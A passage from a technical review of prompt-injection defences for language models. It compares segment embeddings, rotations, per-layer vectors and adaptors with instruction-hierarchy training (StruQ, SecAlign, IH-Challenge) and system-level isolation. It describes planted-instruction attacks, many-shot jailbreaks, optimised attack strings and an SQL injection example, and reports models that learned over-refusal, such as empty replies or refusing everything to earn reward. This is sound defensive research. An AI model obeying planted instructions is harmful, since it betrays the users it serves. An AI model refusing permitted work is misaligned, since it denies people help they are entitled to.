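Zverev and colleagues used a rotation instead of an added vector. Their design, ASIDE, splits each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). It leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation is fixed and adds no weights, and the model learns to use it through ordinary fine-tuning.

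The team trained six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 13 billion weights each, on 51,800 Alpaca examples that contained no attacks. The comparison models had special tokens around each block of text and a written explanation of which blocks were instructions. Even so, the rotation raised the separation score by between 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). Usefulness hardly changed, except that Mistral's SEP utility fell.

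Resistance to actual attacks improved less evenly. Averaged over the six models, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections hidden in text. On a set like the ones in Structured Query, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the drop varied widely between models. Mistral's rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6%, while Llama 3.1 8B's went from 43.3% to 41.3%, which is within the noise.

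In the same experiments, Zverev and colleagues also trained all six models with segment vectors and found no consistent rise in separation and almost no change in average attack success. To see why, they trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell instruction tokens from data tokens by their internal vectors. At the input, the classifier was always right with either design. In later layers, its accuracy with segment vectors fell to roughly the level of a model that had only tags, while its accuracy with the rotation stayed higher.

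One possible reason is that an added vector is easy to remove. It shifts every data token by the same amount, which disrupts computations that worked before, and the quickest way to repair them during fine-tuning may be to subtract the vector. A rotation changes each token differently and may be harder to cancel. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Zverev and colleagues tested whether their signal affects behaviour. In a model already trained with the rotation, they gave the tokens of a hidden probe the vectors of instruction tokens and left the text unchanged. The model then carried out the probe almost twice as often, so the signal does influence whether the model obeys. Even with instruction vectors, though, the model often ignored the probe.

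### Renewing the mark at every layer

If a mark fades with depth, an obvious repair is to keep renewing it. Kariyappa and Suh add a learned vector to every token at the start of every layer, and once more after the last one:

*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ + *s*ⱼ,ᵣ₍ᵢ₎

The index *j* stands for the layer, so each layer has its own vector for each kind of segment. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and three kinds of segment, these vectors contain about 400,000 weights, or 0.005% of the model.

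The experiments compared this design, called Augmented Intermediate Representations, with trained delimiters and with vectors added only at the input. All three versions of each model were trained the same way, first on about 52,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and then on a version of that data with planted instructions. Fixed attacks revealed no clear difference between the designs. They succeeded at most 1% of the time against every trained version, and less than 4% of the time even against models with no defence.

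The designs differed when an automated search used the model's weights to build an attack string for each item. After preference optimisation, the search succeeded on 13% to 32% of items against delimiters, depending on the model, compared with 4% to 47% against vectors at the input and 1.6% to 5.2% against vectors at every layer. Supervised fine-tuning gave weaker defences, but the every-layer design was still the best. It did better than the next best design in all six comparisons, by a factor of between 1.4 and about 9. The searches were short, at 50 or 200 steps, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute figures.

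A signal can fail because it is too small relative to the values in the model's residual stream. The team started the vectors at the same small random size in every model, which worked for Llama but poorly for Qwen. Qwen's residual stream holds much larger values, so the vectors barely changed them. Starting the vectors five times larger improved the defence.

Experiments on Llama 3, following a proposal by the researcher Cem Anil, tested a related method called role embeddings on a different problem. In a many-shot jailbreak, the user's message contains a long fake conversation in which an assistant misbehaves again and again, and the real model picks up the habit. The unlikelihood of a bad reply falls with the number of examples *n* roughly as

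−log *p*(bad reply) ≈ *C* *n*^(−α)

Ordinary fine-tuning against these attacks raises *C* but leaves α unchanged, so an attacker can still succeed by supplying more examples. If α were 0.5, doubling *C* would mean the attacker needed four times as many. Lowering α is a much more effective defence, because each additional example then has less effect.

The experimenters "coloured" every token with its role by editing the residual stream *h*ᵢ:

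*h*′ᵢ = *h*ᵢ − (*h*ᵢ · *r*) *r* + γ‖*h*ᵢ‖ *r* − (*h*ᵢ · *q*) *q*

For a token in the user's message, *r* is a unit vector in the direction of the model's own embedding of the word "user", and *q* is the same for "assistant". For the assistant's tokens, *r* and *q* are swapped. The formula replaces the stream's component along *r* with one whose length is a fixed proportion γ of the stream's length, then removes the component along *q*. The strongest version did this at every layer except the last, with γ = 0.5. The experimenters then fine-tuned the model with a rank-8 LoRA on about 2,000 examples, some showing the correct response to such a jailbreak and others showing normal conversation.

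Fine-tuning with colour flattened the curve (lowered α) more than the same fine-tuning without it. Colouring only the input embeddings also helped, but less. However, on a harmless task in which the model continues a sequence of numbers, the coloured model did worse than the control and gained less from seeing more of the sequence. The colour seems to have made the model slower to learn from any pattern in the user's text, whether the pattern was an attack or essential to a legitimate request. The experimenters thought this side effect might shrink if developers introduced the colours at the start of instruction training instead of at the end, which is plausible, but they had not tried it.

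### Semantic Overlays compared with ordinary LoRA

Penman's overlay also acts at nearly every layer, but what it adds depends on the token. For each token of untrusted text, it computes

*h* ← *h* + *P* [ SiLU(*G* *n*(*h*)) ⊙ *Q* *n*(*h*) ]

Here *n*(*h*) is the token's residual stream scaled to a standard size. The matrices *G* and *Q* each reduce its 4,096 numbers to 128. SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The symbol ⊙ means that the two sets of 128 numbers are multiplied entry by entry, so the first set controls how much of each number in the second gets through. *P* then expands the result back to 4,096 numbers. Like LoRA's *B*, *P* starts at zero.

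LoRA's correction *BAx* has the same narrow bottleneck but no switches. The other main difference is that a segment-specific LoRA would correct the output of particular weight matrices, while the overlay edits the residual stream, from which the layer computes everything else. The overlay's edit to a token therefore affects that token's query, key and value, and stays in the stream for later layers.

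Penman ran simpler edits on the same marked text with the same training data, so comparing the results shows what the added complexity contributes.

| Edit on the marked text | Weights | Separation | Utility | Successful hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% |
| One vector per layer | 0.13 million | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
| Low-rank linear edit (LoReFT) | 2.1 million | 99.0% | 92.8% | 10.1% |
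| Semantic Overlay | 49 million | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% |

The last column comes from TensorTrust, the set of human-written attacks on access-control prompts. The three edits had practically equal results on SEP, where a constant vector per layer is enough. The more flexible edits did better on TensorTrust, which looks nothing like the training data. The number of weights alone does not explain this, because a LoReFT with as many weights as the overlay did no better than the small LoReFT.

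The ordinary LoRAs in the same trials, which acted on every token, had 173 million weights. Their loss of utility lowered their *S* × *U* scores. The overlay handled 92% of items correctly both ways, compared with 78% for a LoRA with text delimiters around the passage and 67% for one with special tokens. If anything, these figures overstate the LoRAs' performance, because Penman reported each LoRA at the point in training where its utility was highest, and the special-token version's utility varied between 20% and 69% from one saved copy to the next.

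Another LoRA had no marker around the passage but still scored 97.8% on separation, with a utility of 64%. It must have relied on other cues, such as the layout of the prompt. A high separation score therefore does not prove that a model uses the source signal it is given.

The trials also complicate the claim that every layer should receive the signal. An early version of the overlay also edited the first layer's input, the token embeddings, and the model became bad at quoting. It reproduced a marked passage exactly 87% of the time, compared with 98% for the base model, and could almost never copy a string of random tokens. Almost all the damage came from editing the embeddings, so it is better to leave them unchanged when the model is frozen. Confining the overlay to the middle layers also fixed the quoting, but the model then solved only 78% of an agent benchmark's harmless tasks, compared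 with 90% when the overlay edited every layer except the first. ASIDE edits only the embeddings, and the model stays useful, presumably because it retrains the whole model around the rotation.

### Doing it with four tokens

*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and gets very good results. It freezes the model and trains just four new tokens, which mark only the beginning and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is 16,384 weights. The training data are about 51,000 Alpaca examples, half of them unchanged. Training teaches the model to give the same reply it would give to the clean input, with an added penalty for preferring the reply that the attack would have produced.

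On four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the share of SEP items where the model followed the planted request fell from 74–87% to about 2%. Three fixed attacks on another benchmark, AlpacaFarm, never succeeded. Without the additional penalty, Llama 3.1 8B followed 34% of the planted SEP requests when Zhao and colleagues put four trained tokens at the front of the prompt, compared with 3.4% when they put tokens at the boundaries.

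This result counts against the view that every token and every layer needs a signal. A frozen model can evidently carry the meaning of a well-trained boundary marker across a passage, at least when the passage is as short as those in SEP and AlpacaFarm. The result also suggests that some of the weakness of ordinary role tags comes from how developers train them.

Two gaps in the testing weaken the result. First, Zhao and colleagues reported the attack rate and a judge's opinion of the quality of normal replies, but not SEP's separation and utility scores. Neither reported measure would reveal a model that had learned to ignore extra requests wherever they appear, which is the fault Penman found in LoRAs with delimiters. Second, their test against an informed attacker only forged the four delimiters, in patterns also used in training. In Kariyappa and Suh's trials, trained delimiters did as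 well as any other defence against fixed attacks but fell well behind once a search could optimise the attack string. Nobody has published the same search against LTBD.

### Where segment-specific adaptors fit

The table gives approximate sizes for a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

| Design | What it adds | Where | Learned? | Added weights | Rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
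| LTBD | Four boundary tokens | Input, at boundaries only | Yes | 16,384 | Frozen |
| Instructional Segment Embedding | One vector per segment | Input, every token | Yes | 16,384 | Fine-tuned |
| ASIDE | A 90-degree rotation | Input, data tokens | No | None | Fine-tuned |
| Role embeddings, strongest version | A fixed vector per role | Every layer but the last, every user and assistant token | No | None | Fine-tuned with LoRA |
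| Augmented Intermediate Representations | One vector per segment and layer | Every layer and after the last, every token | Yes | 0.4 million | Fine-tuned |
| Semantic Overlays | An edit that depends on the token | Every layer but the first, untrusted tokens | Yes | 49 million | Frozen |
| Segment-specific LoRA (untested) | A low-rank correction per segment | Attention matrices in every layer, every token | Yes | 50 million for three segments | Frozen |

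An adaptor is more expressive than a vector, because its correction can vary from token to token. With a constant term, it can also do nearly everything that a vector per layer can. If *s* is the vector added before a layer, a weight matrix *W* turns *x* + *s* into *Wx* + *Ws*, and *Ws* is a constant that the adaptor could learn. This ignores the rescaling that layers apply to their inputs. Adaptors cannot reproduce every design in the table, though. Rotating the input by a matrix *R* changes the output by *W*(*R* − *I*)*x*, where *I* is the identity matrix. For a rotation of 90 degrees, *R* − *I* affects all 4,096 dimensions, far more than a rank-16 correction can imitate.

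For web pages and other text that the model should never obey, Penman's comparison suggests that a simpler method gives most of the benefit of separate adaptors. A developer who wanted only this protection could start with one vector per layer.

Expressiveness should matter more for the user's messages, where the adaptor has to lower the authority of some sentences without damaging what they ask for. Another of Penman's experiments hints at this. The mark was meant to make the model treat a piece of code as if it were in a different programming language, so that copying the code meant translating it. With a constant vector per layer, the model wrote in the new language 97% of the time but attempted the original program's task only 5% of the time. With an edit that depended on the token, it attempted the task 58% of the time. The constant vector apparently obscured the content it was meant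 to relabel. It is unclear whether a linear adaptor would do the same.

The proposed scheme won't necessarily match the good utility figures for overlays. Penman's edit does not apply to the system prompt, the user's request or the tokens the model generates, so the model is identical to the original when the input contains no untrusted text. The proposed scheme, by contrast, applies an adaptor to every segment. Its adaptor for generated text could learn to ignore extra requests in general, as the ordinary LoRAs did, and the reward would have to prevent that.

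Most of the experiments also distinguished only between instructions and data. Kariyappa and Suh put the system prompt and the user's message in the same class, so their results don't show whether a model can tell the two apart. Wu and colleagues gave them separate vectors and reported better resistance to direct injection, but only in single-turn conversations. Teaching a model to tell several marks apart is probably easier than teaching it to give one mark more authority than another. Penman taught a frozen model to recognise twelve different marks, such as "underlined in blue", and it picked out the right passage 99.5% of the time when the marks did not overlap. None of these teams tried to teach a model the relative authority of marks with reinforcement learning.

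A less encouraging report comes from a researcher who had been trying designs of this kind and had considered attention heads that see only certain roles. In the discussion of Ye and colleagues' findings, the researcher wrote that the gains in some pilots were small compared with the baselines. The comment gave no figures, so it is weak evidence against the published results. But those results come mainly from the inventors of each design, working with models of 3 to 13 billion weights, and retests by other teams have had mixed results. Zverev and colleagues found no consistent effect from segment vectors at the input, and on the smallest model that Kariyappa and Suh tested, these vectors did worse than delimiters. Vectors at every layer have done better, since Penman found them effective on a frozen model with quite different training data.

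## The case for training models to rank instructions, without new architecture

Zhao and colleagues got strong results from a frozen model by training only four boundary tokens. Ordinary role tags might work as well if training gave them enough weight. On this view, the architecture is not at fault, and developers should keep the existing tags and train the model on many conversations in which the right reply depends on them. Models already learn what a question mark means this way, without any component built for it.

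Training models to rank instructions is also convenient because it leaves the serving software unchanged. The same kind of training can teach two ranks or five, and developers can improve the result by adding data or computing power. An architectural signal, by contrast, may need new tuning for each model, as Kariyappa and Suh's vectors did for Qwen.

### A rank for every source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Their remedy was an instruction hierarchy, which also ranked the model's own outputs between user messages and tool results.

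A lower-ranked instruction is "aligned" if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and the model should follow it. It is "misaligned" if it opposes them or is unrelated to them, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. For example, if the system prompt tells the model to act as a car salesman, the model should follow a user's request to speak Spanish, but not a request to become a gardening helper or, under this strict definition, to explain the Navier–Stokes equation.

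To create aligned examples, the team split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different ranks. The target was the reply to the whole request, so the model had to combine instructions from several sources. For misaligned examples, the target was usually the reply the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. The team also used reinforcement learning to train a second model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it for confusing the first.

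After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks better on every main test, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks that the team deliberately left out of the training data, such as jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Writing the ranking into the system prompt without training helped much less. However, the trained model was worse at answering harmless questions about its system prompt and benign requests phrased like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to solve this. They also listed special embeddings for each rank as future work, so they did not rule out changing the architecture.

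### StruQ: instructions in the wrong place

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter scheme with two ranks, in which the model follows instructions in the prompt and never those in the data. The application submits the prompt and the data separately, and a program joins them with reserved tokens. Before joining them, the program deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of those tokens. It repeats this until nothing changes, because deleting one such string can join the text on either side into another. Sizhe Chen also led SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and DefensiveTokens, which build on *StruQ*.

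A new token has no meaning at first, and fine-tuning alone did not teach the model to use it, so the team initialized each reserved token with the embedding of the ordinary text it replaced, such as the word "instruction".

StruQ's training set is a modified version of Alpaca. Half of the examples are unchanged. In a quarter, the data ends with an instruction from another, randomly chosen example. In the last quarter, a fake reply comes before the planted instruction to make it look like a new turn. The target is always the answer to the real prompt. The training set needs no malicious instructions, because ordinary ones placed in the data also train the model to ignore instructions there.

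With this training, hand-written attacks on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded at most 2% of the time. One of those attacks had succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended versions of both models. The training hardly changed the quality of ordinary replies. However, attack strings optimised with access to the weights still succeeded more than half the time.

### SecAlign: showing the model the wrong reply

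Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this weakness to StruQ's training objective, which minimises

−log *p*(*y*₊ | *x*)

Here *x* is an input that contains a planted instruction, and *y*₊ is the correct reply. Training raises the probability of that reply at the expense of all the others. But the number of possible replies is astronomically large, so the probability of *y*₋, the reply that obeys the planted instruction, may fall only a little. SecAlign therefore uses a form of preference optimisation called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

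−log σ( β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

In this formula, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, and β is a constant. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the correct reply becomes more likely relative to the wrong one.

The wrong reply takes no extra work to produce, since the planted instruction comes from another example that already has an answer. If the task is to write a program that checks for prime numbers, and the planted question is whether dinosaurs exist, then *y*₊ is the program and *y*₋ is a sentence saying that dinosaurs are extinct.

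On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the wrong reply to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300. The strongest optimised attacks in the study succeeded against StruQ 27% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 45% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. SecAlign cut those rates to 1% and 8%.

### Meta-SecAlign: keeping the model useful

SecAlign seemed to barely reduce models' usefulness until its inventors tested it on larger models doing agent tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecAlign reduced the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed from 59.8% to 6.2%.

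One cause was the position of the planted instructions. SecAlign always put them at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in the last message. In AgentDojo, the user's request is in that position, after a system prompt full of rules. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the model returned an empty reply. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data. This change raised the share of completed tasks from 15.5% to 84.5% in otherwise identical training runs.

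The other cause was the quality of the model replies. SecAlign used answers that an old OpenAI model had written for Alpaca, and training on them pulled newer models towards its style. In Meta-SecAlign, the undefended model writes the correct reply by answering the clean input, and the wrong reply by answering the planted instruction alone. Replies from GPT-5 worked less well, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model. Llama followed 36.2% of planted requests on SEP when trained on GPT-5's replies, compared with 4.0% when trained on its own.

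The finished 70-billion-parameter model lost at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight tests of usefulness. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Completed tasks rose from 59.8% without any defence to 84.5%, but this rise is specific to this Llama model, which had been getting stuck in loops or failing to call its tools. Qwen3.6-27B is more typical. Its attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, and its completed tasks fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

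After the training, the model could still work with text that looks like an instruction. When asked to paraphrase imperative sentences, the undefended Llama paraphrased 19.8% correctly and the defended one 78.9%. This is good evidence that the defended model had learned to treat such sentences as text to work on. But the method assumes that the user is trustworthy, and it does not teach the model to rank a developer above a user.

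### Reinforcement learning on conflicting instructions

Developers can also teach the ranking with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it follows the right instruction. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) warns of three pitfalls. The model may fail because the instructions are complicated, in which case the penalty teaches it nothing about rank. The grader may make mistakes, or the model may find a shortcut to the reward, such as refusing everything.

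A language model can be a poor grader of these conflicts. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests models that judge other models' replies, and in some of its examples the user contradicts the system prompt. Most judges did worse than random guessing on these examples because they tended to prefer replies that obeyed the user. A model trained on rewards from such a judge would learn to put the user's instructions above the system prompt.

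*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a dataset also from OpenAI, replaces the judge with a short Python script for each task. A higher-ranked message sets a simple rule, such as replying in valid JSON, including the word "kiwi", or never revealing a PIN. A lower-ranked message follows, designed to make the model break the rule. The script passes any reply that keeps the higher-ranked rule.

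The hierarchy behind these tasks has a compact definition. Let *F* be the set of replies that the higher-ranked roles allow, and *C* the set of replies that would satisfy the next role's instructions. The model should choose its reply from

*F* ∩ *C* if any reply belongs to both sets, and from *F* otherwise

Taken literally, this discards everything a role has asked for if any part of it conflicts with a higher-ranked rule. A user who asks for the PIN and a reply in Spanish would be entitled to neither. That is stricter than most developers would want, but it doesn't affect training because the scripts check only the higher-ranked rule.

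For the same reason, a model can earn a high reward by refusing too much. A model that declines every request never reveals a PIN or writes a banned word. A bare refusal fails, however, when a rule requires something, such as the word "kiwi". Guo and colleagues also added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden. In one, the higher-ranked message contains a password and a note that it is not confidential, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure.

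To measure the effect of these extra tasks, they trained another model without them. Its average robustness was higher, at 95.7% compared with 94.1% for the model trained on the full dataset. But it was a worse assistant, because its score on tests for needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

A second model, with its safety guardrails removed, writes the lower-ranked messages during training. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, gets a pass or fail result for the reply, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The final message then goes into training. The second model's weights never change, but its messages become more effective because it tests them against a model that keeps improving.

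Across 16 benchmarks, the training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also improved on tasks that a script could not grade. When the system prompt contained a written safety policy, the share of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, the model's score rose from 44% to 100%, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. Human testers who could keep refining their attacks still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks.

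The model became somewhat worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for the style users prefer fell from 46% to 40%. Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight, but a provider might hesitate to accept them in a popular product.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward to teach models to think about rank before answering. Each of the 7,192 tasks has a system-prompt constraint that a program can check. For half of the tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote the user's request to conflict with the constraint. In one, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted sections, while the user wants a meal plan without any special formatting. The right reply is a meal plan with highlighting, since the model should reject only the conflicting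 part of the request.

The system prompt includes a reminder for the model to consider how the two sets of instructions relate and to give the system prompt precedence. When Zheng and colleagues gave rewards at random instead, scores on conflicts did not improve, so the gains did not come merely from practice with the reminder. Supervised training of the whole model on a stronger model's reasoning helped with conflicts but substantially damaged general reasoning.

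### One defence for every segment

Some defences train few parameters, leave the original weights frozen and treat all segments alike. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five new tokens, only about 20,000 numbers in total, with StruQ's objective. Developers put the tokens before the whole input when security matters and leave them out otherwise.

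With these tokens, hand-written attacks succeeded an average of 0.24% of the time across four models on the study's largest benchmark. Defences that change the model's weights do about as well, while other defences that developers can switch on at will let through more than 11% of attacks. Optimised attacks still succeeded 48.8% of the time against the tokens. The tokens' position may also matter, because in Zhao and colleagues' experiments tokens at the boundaries between segments worked much better than tokens at the front.

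Another option is to train a single defensive LoRA. SecAlign is an example, with under 0.5% of the weights trained, in the query and value matrices. *ODILE* (Ozdincer, Simko and colleagues, 2026) presents a rank-16 LoRA for each of seven models, applied to a block of layers inside the network. On Llama-3.3-70B, the LoRA reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 14.04% to 0.01%, and the model completed as many harmless tasks as before.

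A defensive LoRA of this kind applies the same *A* and *B* to every token, whatever its segment. Its only information about a token's source comes from the role tags, through attention, though training can make the model use that information better. With one adaptor per segment, the software would supply the information directly.

A single adaptor is easier to deploy because engineers can merge it permanently into the model's weights. Separate adaptors can't be merged this way, because they apply different corrections to different tokens. If engineers leave a single adaptor unmerged, they can set the strength of the defence by multiplying the adaptor's correction by a number between 0 and 1. In Meta-SecAlign, increasing the strength steadily reduced attack success but made the model slightly less useful. Separate adaptors would allow finer control, since a developer could strengthen the one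 for tool results without changing the one for user text.

Penman's ordinary LoRAs learned to ignore extra questions wherever they appeared, which seemed to favour applying the correction only to untrusted text. Meta-SecAlign weakens that argument. It also acts on every token, but it kept nearly all of its usefulness on agent tasks when trained with better-placed injections and the model's own replies as targets.

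### How well models obey when nobody is attacking

Conflicts also arise without ill intent. A developer might forbid the word "example", and a user unaware of the ban might ask for a couple of examples. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests 32 model configurations on this case and 2,322 other conflicts, running each scenario five times. Many of the scenarios include blunt requests to break a rule, or instructions planted in tool results, but no attacker revises them in response to the model.

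On average, the models kept the system prompt's rule in 84.6% of conflicts with the user and kept to the user's task in 69.6% of conflicts with a tool result. In control scenarios without a conflict, they succeeded 96.6% and 98.3% of the time respectively, so most of the failures came from the conflict itself. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time against instructions in tool results, while Qwen 3 235B succeeded only 5.4% of the time. Grok 4.20 succeeded in 92.7% of conflicts with users but only 61.2% of conflicts with tool results.

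Obedience also depended on the kind of rule. Models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool result, they resisted 77.7% of attempts to trigger unauthorised actions but only 49.8% of attempts to change the reply's language, wording or layout. Training has plausibly taught many models to reject dangerous-looking requests more thoroughly than to ignore any instruction in a tool result. *Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) had earlier examined the related question of whether models favour certain kinds of constraint regardless of who imposes them.

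The wording of a system prompt also affects how often a model follows it. In 99 direct conflicts, the model followed a plain rule 78.3% of the time. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, the figure rose to 93.2%. It fell to 85.0% when the prompt also prescribed an exact refusal, partly because the model then had to produce that refusal to pass.

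IHEval, a 2025 benchmark, includes tasks in which the instructions agree and tasks in which they conflict. Zheng and colleagues ran it on five models that reason before answering. The table shows scores for both kinds of task before training, then the conflict scores with the reminder about rank, and then the conflict scores after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Instructions agree | Instructions conflict | Conflict, with reminder | Conflict, after training |
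|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.5% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.3% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93.6% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 49.2% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

The three Qwen3 models lost about 50 points when the instructions conflicted, and training recovered about half of that. The newer Qwen3.6 lost much less. A reminder alone brought it to 91%, and training added little more. Evidently it could already tell the system prompt from the user's message, but often failed to act on the difference without a reminder.

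GPT-5-Mini already followed system prompts fairly well before OpenAI's extra training. It scored between 82% and 92% on Mu and colleagues' three tests of this ability before the training, and between 89% and 96% after it.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which covers eight models and simple conflicts over formatting, vocabulary and style, reports the least favourable result for existing training. An instruction carried more weight in the system prompt than in the user's message in some models, equal weight in others, and less weight in still others. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system prompt's advantage grew with model size.

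### The trainers' reply

Supporters of training can attribute much of this to gaps in the training data. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found one such gap in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*. They divide a task into a goal, such as summarising a paper, and constraints, such as using exactly three bullet points. OpenAI's IH-Challenge and a similar training set from NVIDIA contain conflicts between two constraints or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

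The team built 9,544 of these from pairs of text-processing instructions. In one, the system prompt says to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user says to swap upper and lower case throughout the system prompt. If *T*ₛ and *T*ᵤ are the operations that the system message *s* and the user message *u* describe, the two candidate replies are

correct: *T*ₛ(*u*), wrong: *T*ᵤ(*s*)

A Python program computes both, so no judge is needed. The instructions also appear with their positions reversed, so the model has to rely on the role rather than the wording, as with the swapped conversations suggested for segment-specific adaptors.

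Chen and colleagues trained two models on these pairs with DPO, using a single LoRA for each. They divided each model's score on tasks with conflicting instructions by its score on matching tasks without conflicts. Across four benchmarks, including IHEval and IH-Benchmark, this ratio rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. Training on the pairs and a subset of NVIDIA's data raised the ratio by 18.0 and 10.5 points more than training on the subset alone. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. In a few categories the ratio exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better when there was a conflict. The team regards this as a sign of excessive caution and recommends adding conversations without conflicts to the training data.

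The gains are impressive because the training examples look nothing like the tests. After training on English text puzzles, one model no longer ran an installation command that it found in a file while analysing a code repository. If training on a single missing type of instruction conflict can produce gains this large, failures on current benchmarks are weak evidence about the limits of ordinary tags.

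Other teams are changing what the model learns from each conflict, or what it does before answering. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and builds the severity of a violation into the loss. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), by Kariyappa and Suh, has a model check the latest message for conflicts with higher-ranked instructions and write a specific warning about any it finds before it answers. Qwen3.6's response to a simple reminder suggests that such a step could help models that have learned the ranking but fail to apply it.

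There is also some evidence that models that fail to follow the system prompt contain information that training could use. *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user over the system prompt, but a linear classifier could predict from its residual stream which one it would follow. Pushing the stream in a direction derived from such classifiers raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The experiment covered only four conflicts in one model, and predicting the model's choice doesn't show that it reliably represents who wrote each instruction.

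Commercial models' high scores are harder to interpret because providers do not publish their full architectures. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect record against instructions in tool results therefore cannot show that tags and training were enough. Direct comparisons are more informative. Kariyappa and Suh compared vectors at every layer with delimiters, using the same training, and the vectors did better, at least against optimised attacks. Both researchers also worked on the goal–goal study, which used only ordinary tags, so it remains open how much their vectors would add after that study's training.

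## The case for putting the security boundary outside the model

Better training and stronger source signals make a model harder to fool, but developers still can't know how it will respond to text that nobody has tried. Many security engineers conclude that no trained component, adaptors included, should be the only thing protecting a user's bank statements from an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan AI and several US universities, argues that developers should treat the model as an operating system treats an unfamiliar program. The model can request any action, but separate software carries it out only if explicit rules allow it.

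### What a parameterised query guarantees

The usual starting point is SQL injection. Suppose a website finds a customer's record by pasting whatever name the visitor types into a database query:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Ada'
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of Ada closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer. A parameterised query prevents this by putting a placeholder where the name belongs. The database receives the name separately, works out the structure of the query without it, and then compares the name with the entries in the column. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), stresses that the database can then never interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains.

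Segment-specific adaptors reproduce half of this arrangement, since the owner of a web page cannot change the label on its tokens. But a database never has to understand the name it looks up, whereas a model has to use the content of the tomato page to decide what to write. That content reaches each generated token *t* through attention:

output for token *t* = Σ(trusted *j*) *a*ₜⱼ *v*ⱼ + Σ(untrusted *j*) *a*ₜⱼ *v*ⱼ

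An adaptor for tool text changes the second sum, but the layer still adds both sums into one vector, and every later step uses that total. To match the database's guarantee, developers would have to show that no attacker's text could make the second sum steer the reply towards the planted link. Training only makes such steering unlikely for text similar to the training examples.

David C goes further and writes that a language model only predicts the next token and makes no distinction between data and instructions. That is too strong for a model like ASIDE, which receives data tokens in rotated form. His conclusion still holds, though, because the network has to learn how to respond to the rotation.

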